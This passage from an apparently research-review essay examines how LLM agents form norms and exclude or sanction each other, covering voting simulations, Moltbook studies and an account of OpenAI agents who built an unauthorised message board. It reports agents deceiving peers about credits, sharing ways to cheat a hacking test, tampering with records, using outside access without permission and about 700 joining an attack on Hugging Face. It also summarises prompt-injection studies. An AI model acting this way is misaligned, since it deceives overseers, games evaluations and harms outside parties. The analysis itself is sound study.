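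If agents permanently exclude anyone with a refusal on record, a single false report can exclude a helpful agent for good. If 2% of reports about an always helpful agent wrongly describe a refusal, the chance that it still has a clean record after 50 reports is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Exclusion can also spread, because refusing to help the wrongly accused agent counts as a refusal too. Reports in ordinary language can include the reason for a refusal. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply among agents that hadn't been told what the digits meant, and several models did worse even when they had been told.

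The never-forgive rule comes from the theoretical part of their work, but Chen's agents sometimes behaved much as if they were following it. After two members of an agent's own group had targeted it for five rounds, it gave them almost nothing. Agents running on the strong models still gave the offenders almost nothing 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended, even if the offenders had apologised or returned the points.

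### Ignoring and blocking

An agent that ignores a message still has the text in its prompt, so the message can influence it. Blocking stops the harness from delivering the message. A blocked agent can no longer persuade or warn the others, and it may not find out why nobody answers.

The neutral acts in Lee's study are the closest thing to ignoring in these experiments. The program chose the partners, so agents could treat the other group coolly but could not avoid it. In Chen's study, agents could withdraw. After mistreatment by their own group, agents on most models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points, giving little even to members who had taken no part in it. When Chen let the mistreated agents give up 3 points to change groups, 92% to 100% of them left on 14 of the 15 models.

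None of the minimal-group or gossip experiments gave agents a way to block each other, so they can't show whether agents would block rule-breakers, or anyone who disagreed with them. People do sometimes exclude agents, as one software project did when it rejected an agent's code.

### Voting a member out

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a shared fishery for up to 12 rounds. An agent needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings don't cover this. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity, so the agents can safely take half the capacity every round. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56 and the safe catch to 28. Five agents need 35 and four need exactly 28, so the group could live on the safe catch if it removed one member.

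The agents wrote laws as short programs that could limit catches, move money or remove a member. Software tested each law and showed voters a preview of its effects, and a majority could pass it. Across all versions of the fishery, agents running on eight models made 2,171 proposals. About 367 would have removed a member named in the preview, and about six of those passed. Catch limits passed 35% of the time.

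The agents' reluctance to remove a member depended heavily on what the ballot showed. Rehm took one law from a run and changed when it would remove somebody. When the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, 8% of voters approved. When the removal would happen in a later round and the preview showed no effect, 55% approved. Two thirds of the voters shown the law's summary still mentioned the removal in their reasons. Naming the future victim lowered approval by 39 percentage points when the victim was the voter and by 6 when it was another agent.

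Under the harshest scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Telling voters that a removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 points, while telling them that the agent would not survive cut it by only 10.

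The replay used a single law, so these percentages may not carry over to other rules. Still, an operator who lets agents vote on access should check for rules that look harmless now but exclude someone later. Groups could also avoid starvation without removing anyone. When the shared treasury started with 100 units, the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five members stayed in ten of the eleven runs without starvation.

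### Emergence World

In May 2026 the company Emergence AI published a much longer experiment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, that ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five towns.

Agents had more than 120 tools, such as writing blogs and punching other agents. They had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it reached zero. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software still let agents steal, punch and burn down buildings. Any agent could make a proposal at the town hall to change the constitution, create an agent or delete one. If the proposal got 70% of the votes, a separate administrator agent carried it out.

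Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's web account, supplies the crime totals:

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All dead within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes; all dead within seven days after neglecting their survival |
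| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Seven deaths, after which crime levelled off |

Most of these deaths can't be read as exclusion. The GPT-5-mini agents died without casting a vote, and the survival figures combine deaths from lack of energy with removals by vote. The company's web account names only one removal that passed, of an agent called Mira. It doesn't give the number of removal proposals or mention any that failed. The company has released the voting logs, so other researchers could count the proposals.

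According to Emergence AI, Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after governance and relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Because Mira's vote was decisive, other agents must have voted for removal too, six of them if all ten agents voted.

The company's account doesn't name the town, but it was probably the mixed one. The Claude and Gemini towns lost nobody, and the GPT-5-mini town held no votes. Grok's town lasted only four days, too short for an episode that the company presents as surfacing only after a long run. In the mixed town, Mira ran on Gemini 3 Flash and committed 102 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. The other voters may therefore have meant the removal as a sanction, but the company doesn't report their reasons.

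Agents in the mixed town also voted to create a new member, an agent called Lux, and wrote it a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

The company concludes that safe agents can pick up bad norms from others, because Claude agents committed crimes only in the mixed town, where they had three violations in 8,168 actions. The Grok agents' violation rate changed much more and in the opposite direction, from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, but they falsely claimed to be out of credits in 18 verified cases, usually to get others to send them some.

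Emergence AI ran each configuration several times but reports only one run of each, which it chose as representative. It says that the numbers varied between runs while the overall course stayed the same. Its crime totals for the mixed town also differ, with 352 on the website and 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent. Outside researchers would need the other runs to judge how typical Mira's removal was.

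The prompts also encouraged conflict. One agent had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and another had instructions to use its resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Every town had the same roles, so these instructions can't explain why the towns turned out so differently, but they may have increased conflict in all of them. The agents also ran on the companies' cheaper models rather than their strongest.

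### Exclusion that nobody offered

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the means of exclusion. Lee and Chen displayed group labels and had agents decide how to treat each side. Zhu and colleagues built in the gossip, Rehm let laws change membership, and Emergence World had an administrator ready to delete agents. One game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) even requires every agent to vote for a removal each round, so its removals are weak evidence of what agents would choose to do.

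Rehm's agents had alternatives to exile. They could have written only catch limits and welfare laws, and reminding voters that the rules allowed exile made little difference to their votes. Formal expulsion also depends on a system that can enforce it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that in such simulations one party runs all the agents and the engine that applies the rules, whereas agents from different companies often have no authority they all trust.

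In the clearest case of agents devising exclusion themselves, some agents on Anthropic's shared server used ordinary commands to lock out their rivals. They were competing to finish incompatible tasks, and each acted alone. None of these experiments shows a group excluding one of its own members without a tool or prompt suggesting it.

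## Norms and sanctions on social networks of agents

On Moltbook, the forum that opened to agents in January 2026, no experimenter hands out points or gives agents tokens to fine each other with. Agents can still object in a comment or vote a post down, so researchers should be able to see whether they uphold standards of their own accord. Several research teams report that they do. But people could also post under an agent's name, so it is hard to tell whether these standards come from the agents or from people.

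### How Moltbook works

An agent joins Moltbook through its owner, who is its operator. Owners typically run their agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and describe the agent's personality in a text file. Moltbook supplies a second file that explains how to use the site and suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its owner with that day. According to Li, on each timed visit the agent reads some posts, decides whether to write anything, and goes dormant until the next visit. It can also respond at once when another agent mentions it.

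Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Every post belongs to a topic board called a submolt, which any agent can create. The up and down votes on an author's posts and comments make up its karma.

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr created Moltbook, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm that advised on its sale to Meta. On 10 March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to buy the site and that its team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* says that Meta was interested in a registry that ties verified agents to human owners, and that existing customers could keep using the site temporarily.

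The site was still busy months later, but most of its agents had arrived early. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from about 184,000 agents up to 31 July 2026. Another dataset has about 148,000 agents by the end of February, though the comparison is rough because the two crawls differ in coverage.

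### Warnings about risky instructions

Agents on Moltbook often tell each other what to do, and some of the advice could do damage if another agent followed it. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked whether other agents object. They used 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from a dataset of 14,490 agents and proceeded as follows:

1. They made a list of cue words, including commands ("run", "execute"), words of obligation ("should", "must") and markers of instructions ("steps", "how to").
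2. For each post, they divided the number of cue words by the total number of words. Any post that scored above zero counted as "action-inducing".
3. They used keywords to sort comments into endorsement, norm enforcement, toxicity and other. Norm enforcement covered warnings and objections, with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this".
4. They compared the comments under action-inducing posts with those under all other posts.

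The word list flagged 7,173 posts, or 18.4%, as action-inducing. Most comments were classed as "other", and endorsements were more common than warnings. Warnings made up a larger share of comments under action-inducing posts than under other posts, and endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. Insults were rare under both. Manik and Wang show these shares only in charts and call the difference significant without describing a statistical test, so its size and certainty are hard to judge.

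The word list is also broad. It includes "do" and "use", and it would flag "I should think more about memory" as well as an instruction to run an unknown script. Longer posts are more likely to contain at least one cue word, and they may attract different comments for other reasons. Posts about security probably contain many commands, and the comments under them would use words like "unsafe" even when they agree with the post. The comparison needs to control for topic and length. It also leaves out at least 85% of posts, which had no comments in the data.

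*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower set of posts. The study covered 27,269 agents over nine days, from 28 January to 5 February, and used pattern matching to find attacks, such as attempts to make other agents ignore their instructions. Agents objected to attack posts more often than they complied, but usually they did neither. Of the responses, 7.5% were defensive, 4.9% were compliant, 17.0% discussed the post as philosophy, and the rest, about 71%, were neutral. Agents that wrote compliant comments may not have done what the post asked.

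Even a clear increase in warnings might not reflect a norm among the agents. Developers train models to be careful with unknown code, and a model with this training would post the same warning before it had seen how other agents on Moltbook behaved. Researchers could test this by showing the posts to fresh copies of the models outside the site.

An agent may also warn others because its owner told it to. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 people who ran agents on Moltbook. One of them had instructed his agent to oppose harmful content. In a dataset like Manik and Wang's, that agent's replies would count as norm enforcement among agents.

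### Templates and complaints about spam

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts from the site's first month. To look for norms, they grouped posts with similar content within each of the 189 boards that had at least 100 posts. They then had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. The model found a clear norm in 406 of the 861 groups, and 130 of the 189 boards had at least one such group.

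These groups are better described as templates. A recurring format shows that posts are alike, but not that members would object to a different one. Copies of one model can make the same choice without any rule, as Anthropic's branch names showed. Other templates were technical requirements. More than half of the posts in the data belonged to "mbc-20", a token-trading scheme in which agents claimed tokens by posting a short code snippet in a fixed format. A post in the wrong format presumably wouldn't work, so nobody would have to enforce the format.

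Feng and colleagues also used the token posts, which software can recognise by their code, to check the language model's judgement. The groups that the model described as token posts consisted almost entirely of them. This shows that the model can identify a distinctive format, but not that it can tell a norm from a habit.

On 9 February, agents published 356,389 token posts, 96% of all posts that day. Feng and colleagues identified 160 boards unrelated to tokens, 47 of which had received token posts. Across the 160 boards, they found 886 posts that discussed the token scheme in ordinary language. Agents objected directly in 217 of these and expressed milder annoyance in 88. One agent complained of "mint spam" and "zero actual conversations".

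| Boards unrelated to tokens | Boards discussing the scheme | Of these, boards with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Token posts had appeared there | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| No token posts had appeared there | 60 | 30 (50%) |

The complaints are closer to a norm than the templates are, because in them the agents apply the standard that a discussion board is for discussion to a kind of post that had not existed a few weeks earlier. Models learn from human forums that people dislike spam, but the agents still had to recognise this scheme as spam.

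Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints in untouched boards as enforcement across communities. A simpler explanation is that agents saw token posts in a feed that mixes boards and may have complained wherever they usually wrote. Another agent, for example, complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs". The complaints were also separate posts rather than replies to the offenders, who may never have read them. Agents posted only 305 complaints in a month with nearly 600,000 token posts, although many of those token posts were in boards meant for them.

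### Whether votes and boards change what agents write

Votes are the most common sanction on Moltbook, and Feng and colleagues argue that agents respond strongly to them. For each of 9,214 agents, they identified the most upvoted post and measured how similar the agent's other posts were to its profile description before and after that post. Similarity fell for 71% of the agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256.

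This is weaker evidence of drift towards rewarded behaviour than it seems. The measure shows agents moving away from their profiles, but it doesn't show them moving towards the kind of post that earned the votes. Similarity also falls over time, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh in a separate analysis of agents active for at least a week. An agent that joined the token rush in February would have moved away from its profile whether or not anyone had upvoted it. Splitting each agent's history at a random post as well, and comparing the two drops in similarity, would show how much of the original drop is related to votes.

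The evidence that votes make agents post more has a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues calculated the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. If votes had no effect and that post fell at a random point, the share would average about half. It was around 60% for the agents with the most karma and about 35% for those with middling karma. So only the most popular agents posted more after their most upvoted post than before it, and an agent that posts more also has more chances to collect karma.

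*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a longer record to examine whether boards shape their members. The researchers measured how similar the posts in each of 42 boards were, week by week, from late January to 6 May 2026. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 boards and significantly less alike in eight. Specialised boards tended to converge, while large general ones such as "introductions" didn't.

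A board's posts can become more alike because members adjust to each other or because the membership changes. The two explanations predict different things:

| What the researchers measured | If members adapt | If boards attract and keep similar agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by long-standing members | Become more alike | Stay about as alike as before | Flat or less alike in most boards |
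| Newcomers' first posts | Start out unlike the board | Already resemble the board | Similarity of 0.47 to the chosen board, 0.34 to a random one |
| How long agents keep posting | No particular difference | Agents that fit in stay longer | 3.69 weeks for those that fit in, 3.40 for the others |

The results suggest that boards converge because their membership changes. Long-standing members did not become significantly more alike in any of the converging boards, although they had had the most time to adapt. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* had similarly found that taking part hardly changes individual agents. The results also weaken the claim in *MoltNet* that agents conform to the norms of their boards.

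Still, the result for newcomers may mostly reflect topics. A first post about a cryptocurrency will resemble other posts on a cryptocurrency board whatever its style. The researchers tested this with the agents' public profiles, which explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers fitted in. But an agent's private instructions, which the dataset doesn't include, may specify its topics in far more detail. An owner who told an agent to post about security would in effect have chosen its board.

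Posts that fit a board also get better scores, which could be a mild sanction against standing out. The effect is small. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* reports a coefficient of 0.28 for similarity to the board's average post, in a regression that predicts log(1 + score). An increase of 0.1 in similarity therefore goes with an increase of about 3% in 1 + score. The agents that stayed for months didn't move towards what the votes favoured.

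Lai and colleagues found a different kind of change in data up to 15 June: agents became more repetitive during their first four weeks. They measured the average distance in content between an agent's posts and comments within a week, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79, and the agents' figure fell by about 0.013 per week over those four weeks. The content of agents' posts and comments also moved slightly closer to that of the most similar ones by other agents.

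*Attraction, Not Adaptation* found that posts drawn from across the boards became less alike over time. Both results can be true if the site is splitting into tighter clusters that are moving apart. Agents would then become more like their nearest neighbours, while two agents chosen at random would have less in common. Neither result requires agents to follow a norm, and an agent that repeats itself may have narrow instructions.

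### Talk of governance, and attacks with huge scores

Zhang and colleagues make larger claims, reporting that agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. Their evidence for governance is a keyword search that found 99,952 mentions in posts and comments. Models are trained on a great deal of text about constitutions and councils, so it's not surprising that they write about them when they join a new community. A count of mentions doesn't show whether any group adopted or enforced a rule. Many groups had no time to do either, since 47.3% of boards were dead within an hour of their creation.

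Zhang and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the agents' social life. They found 148,273 pairs of agents in which at least one had replied to the other, but both had replied in only 4.1% of those pairs. Nearly 89% of comments answered a post directly, and fewer than one in a thousand were two or more levels down in a thread. Feng and colleagues found a reciprocity of 2.9% over the whole first month.

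Low reciprocity makes it hard for norms to develop, because other agents can only learn that a rebuke worked if the offender replies or behaves differently where they can see it. Agents that comment once and never return provide little of this feedback. Di Ciocco and colleagues, whose data run to the end of July, found that exchanges on Moltbook remained mostly one-way, like broadcasts, after the chaotic early weeks. They found far more back-and-forth on Reddit from January to July 2008, when its users had just become able to create their own communities.

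In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues report that social engineering, which means talking a target into doing something it shouldn't, made up 31.9% of the attacks they detected. Prompt injection, which plants commands in text that an agent will read, made up 3.7%, and a category they call API injection made up most of the rest. These figures measure how often people or agents tried each method, not how often it worked, so they don't show what agents reward. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call social engineering the more effective method, partly because attack posts had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts.

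The scores can't be trusted, though. The top post had 730,718 upvotes when the dataset contained 27,269 agents, so each agent would have had to upvote it about 27 times. Zhang and colleagues describe a post that revealed a flaw in the voting system and included working code that sent 50 vote requests at once. The four highest-scoring posts, all social engineering, received more than half of the attack posts' points. Without them, the average attack post would score at most about 135.

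Three of these four posts came from accounts called SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li found that these accounts and a fourth wrote 32.4% of the comments he examined. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person probably ran all four, although their comments were varied enough to leave some doubt. It is therefore more likely that someone manipulated the votes than that agents admired the attacks. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* uses a dataset that comes from the same archive but runs to May. No post in it scores above 8,014, so the inflated scores had apparently gone by then.

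The four accounts posted almost all of their comments on 5 February, the last of the nine days that Zhang and colleagues studied. The study's percentages for defensive and philosophical replies may therefore partly reflect one operator's scripts.

### Who is behind the accounts

People could manipulate more than votes on Moltbook. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site had left its database open to anyone. According to Li, the database showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped an owner from registering more with a simple loop. The exposed data also let people post as any agent. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that a person used an agent's credentials to publish a dramatic post that went viral.

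The average of 88 is weak evidence about the agents that take part, because most registered agents never posted. Li counted 55,932 authors in the first two weeks. Lai and colleagues listed 845 regular agents for a survey, and each belonged to a different account on the social network X. They had selected agents with a traceable owner and fairly distinctive posts, so the list isn't representative, but it shows that hundreds of agents on Moltbook weren't part of a large fleet.

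Li's posting-rhythm test covered only the 18% of authors who had posted at least five times. It classed 15.3% of them as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The test uses the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts (their standard deviation divided by their mean), with cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.0.

The test probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes up. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts on a random fraction p of its visits, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of 0.71 and falls in the unclear group, even though nobody prompted it. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. But skipping visits at random can't raise the CoV above 1, so the accounts in the top group need another explanation, such as a changed schedule, an outage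 or a person.

A regular rhythm doesn't prove autonomy either. The accounts that Li calls autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about every two hours. Moltbook instructs agents to wait at least four hours between visits, so many of the most regular accounts must have followed some other schedule. A spam script on a timer would look just as regular.

Li's main support for the test is that irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting just after the shutdown that followed the leak, supposedly because people were running them. But if the outage counts as one of the intervals between posts, it makes any account that posted both before and after it look irregular. Li gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but the times in the paper, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. With a gap that long, an agent that posted every four hours, ten times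 before the outage and 20 times after it, would have a CoV of about 1.9. That is well inside the human-influenced range, even though the agent never missed a scheduled post while the site was up.

In another analysis, Li calculated the CoV within three-day windows, which keeps the outage from affecting the figures for the days after the restart. The share of accounts that looked autonomous rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. Li attributes this increase to agents on timers resuming before people did, which contradicts the explanation for the 87.7%. The restart therefore does little to confirm the test, and nobody has a set of posts with known authors to check it against.

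Li also traced each of six themes that had made headlines to the first account to post about it, and none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. One theme was Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that Zhang and colleagues present as developed by agents on their own. Its founding post came from an account that posted at irregular intervals and included the line "63 Prophet seats remain". Another theme, in which agents wrote about "my human", came from Moltbook's own list of suggested topics. Li adds that all six themes became less common after the restart, as one would expect if people had been pushing them, although interest in a new website also fades by itself.

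Even a perfect timing test would miss much of what owners do. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 50 of the 53 owners had changed their agent's setup during the period covered, and about two thirds made changes at least once a week. Such a change affects every later post without altering when the agent posts. One owner broadened his agent's topics after noticing that it always responded to the same things. Another didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned karma and nobody flagged it as spam.

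Sanctions on Moltbook may also work through these owners. An owner who sees that an agent's posts get few votes, or that others treat them as spam, might rewrite its instructions. The agent then behaves differently, although the sanction may have had no effect on the model. This could explain some of the drift that Feng and colleagues found after popular posts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't show how much of the agents' behavior comes from their own decisions.

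### Which findings on norms survive

The authorship problem affects some findings much more than others. The low reciprocity is fairly reliable as a description of the site, because separate teams found it in different periods and it persisted after both the four prolific accounts and the token rush. It is unclear whether agents left to themselves would talk to each other more.

The conclusion that boards mainly attract similar members also holds up reasonably well, because it doesn't depend on who chose the board. If owners chose it, that would still be sorting, but the idea that the agents were looking for a community that suited them would not hold.

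Accounts on Moltbook did post the warnings and the complaints about spam. The complaints appeared on 51 boards, so they probably weren't the work of one person, although a single owner could have run several of the accounts. The complaints are the best evidence from Moltbook that agents hold each other to a standard. The warnings are weaker evidence, since training or an owner's instructions could explain them just as well. The claims that agents founded institutions and rewarded attacks on their own safety rules are unreliable.

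Researchers could use data that is already public to see how many of the accounts behind the 305 complaints look automated, by calculating the intervals between each account's posts and excluding the outage. They could use the same data to check whether the complaints had any effect. Token posts are easy to identify by their code, so researchers should be able to see whether accounts stopped posting them in a board after someone there objected. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions they flagged, and neither they nor Feng and colleagues report what the offenders did next.

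## The rules agents made on an unauthorised message board

It is often unclear whether an agent or its owner wrote a post on Moltbook. Authorship is much clearer on a message board that OpenAI's agents set up without permission in July 2026, because OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that created them, and six more to a probable author (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

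OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. The agents were meant to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, using the store as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used the board to share ways of cheating on the test and tampering with records of their work, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

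According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. No prompt told the agents to cooperate, but agents given those tasks all stood to gain if one of them found a way around the test.

### From an empty mailbox to a convention

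Agents quickly settled on ways of giving their names, addressing replies and marking a message as a question, a request or a result. They also began their messages with the same two letters, so that the messages appeared ahead of other entries in the listing. Wijk and colleagues examined the other entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, so agents seem to have almost always followed this convention.

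Personal mailboxes took longer to catch on. A mailbox was a separate folder where others could leave messages for one agent. The investigators reconstructed its history:

1. At 21:13 UTC on 9 July, an agent made a mailbox and announced it on the board. No agent ever posted in it.
2. About five hours later, a second agent ran into trouble because the main list had become so long. It reasoned that a folder for replies would break with the existing convention, made one anyway and asked others to use it. It had apparently not seen the first mailbox.
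3. A few minutes later, the second agent wanted to write to a colleague with the same task. The colleague had no mailbox, so the message went in the main list.
4. Around five hours after that, the colleague left a message in the second agent's mailbox. It later made its own, and the second agent posted there.
5. About eight hours after the second agent had made its mailbox, yet another agent made one. Within seven minutes, a different agent inspected it and copied the idea, reasoning that a mailbox would be shorter to read than the main list. The copy eventually held 124 entries.

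The last step is the earliest case the investigators found in which an agent clearly copied the idea rather than coming up with it independently. By 13 July, their software had labelled about 19,500 entries as using mailboxes, although this count includes some that used other channels.

A mailbox is useful only if others post in it, so it fits Bicchieri's definition of a convention. Both agents that invented mailboxes announced them, but the second had a colleague with the same task and a reason to reply, which may be why its mailbox survived. Unlike the interchangeable names in laboratory experiments, mailboxes also solved a problem that grew with every message, and some agents may have adopted them for that reason alone.

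### Holds, vetoes and owners

The agents also developed a small set of signals to avoid overwriting each other's work in shared files. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to give permission, and VETO or STOP to block an action. An owner was the agent responsible for a file or job. Between 7 and 13 July, agents posted 3,810 messages that the investigators classed as coordination, which included these signals, plans and assignments.

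In one case, a team had prepared a file that only its owner was supposed to write to the shared store. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but was unsure whether breaking the single-writer rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It looked for a precedent and found that another member had once waited a while before making an emergency replacement, so it announced a countdown to doing the same. Nobody vetoed the plan, and it uploaded its copy. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

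The teammate applied the rule to a situation it didn't cover, treated a breach as needing justification, and gave others a chance to object. The owner's thanks suggest that it accepted the exception. This is closer to a norm in Bicchieri's sense than anything in the naming game, although no agent was sanctioned.

Another agent used the same procedure in a way that defeated its purpose. It announced a high-stakes proposal, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds. Agents see a new message only when they next read the board, so hardly any could have answered in time. The proposing agent noted that there had been no veto and went ahead.

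Agents also broke holds. One agent discovered that someone had changed a shared store of code despite its HOLD. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent and planned to reverse the change and post a VETO. OpenAI reproduces a complaint about another agent that had ignored requests to pause. One agent noticed that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. Nobody has counted how often agents obeyed holds.

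These rules mostly protected members from each other. An agent that had gained access to an outside company's computing service checked the board and found no HOLD. It took the lack of an objection from its peers as permission to see what the access allowed, though the service's owner had no say in this.

### The agent that handed out work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder but could do much more work before its run ended. The founder sent it detailed notes and let it take over. The new agent thought the agents were duplicating too much work and began to assign jobs.

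The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from close to 20% at first to about 5% by 11 July, when others were organising the attack. Agents that accepted a job often passed parts of it on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

Nobody had elected the coordinator, and the investigators describe no power to punish agents that ignored it. Its main advantages were probably that it had the founder's notes and had been running for a long time. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the board with the groups people form when a disaster cuts their usual means of communication. On this reading, the agents had an emergent hierarchy in which some directed others for a time, but none had a stable rank or could enforce its commands.

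Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside the board ended their runs. By early that day, all eleven agents that the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, but this doesn't show how much the group depended on its leaders, since many ordinary members had stopped too.

### Signatures after an impersonation

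On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted under the wrong one and set off an action by accident. Another agent reasoned that a message might come from an impostor, since anyone could post under any name. This was a serious weakness because the agents needed to know who had issued a HOLD or a GO.

An agent coordinating others that day then began to sign its messages. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check against a matching public key. Wijk and colleagues believe the agent wanted members to be able to prove who had given a hold, a go-ahead or a veto, though they didn't find its transcript. The first key appeared at 07:33, and 18 more agents had published theirs by 09:51. These 19 agents signed 429 messages by the end of the day.

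A valid signature showed only that a message came from the holder of a particular key, not that the holder was entitled to give orders. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

The practice of signing messages continued after its first users had gone. After 13 July, a new set of agents found the board, picked up the method from the earlier messages, and signed many more. Agents could therefore learn the practice from the written record without ever having dealt with its inventors.

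The board could also pass on mistakes. Simon points out that a group may coordinate well while holding false beliefs or doing things nobody authorised. Members of this board believed the test's grader would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, and they organised much of their work around getting past that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

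### Pressure to make sacrifices

The false belief made some members seem expendable. Agents that had seen an improperly obtained answer called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to disqualify them whatever they did next. The coordinator often told a long-running agent to act as a recruiter. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that might help the group but could ruin their own tasks.

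One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and finally, "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but continued, "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep its promise, though the investigators couldn't establish whether it ran the experiment.

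Another agent had a very large budget left and worried that going ahead would mean giving up its own chance. Others kept urging it, and it eventually concluded that its prospects were close to nothing and the sacrifice was rational. Agents didn't always give in. The agent that had invented one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the small benefit to others didn't justify the risk to its task.

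The group sometimes asked for consent and learned from losses. One go-ahead was conditional on the agent accepting "permadeath", the permanent failure of its task. In an earlier test, a volunteer announced a risky attempt to restart its system and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others declared the damage permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, whereas several reasoning models contributed little in the public goods games. But agents usually gave up very little by posting a discovery, and doing so didn't lower their own scores. Agents that thought they were disqualified also had less to lose by taking risks. The sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of generosity than the agents' language suggests.

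Agents also responded to pressure when no other agent was recruiting them. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that had paused because it thought its next step would be unauthorised. A second agent, which had no more right to authorise the step than the first, posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and carried on.

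Agents joined more often for the grader than for social reasons. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

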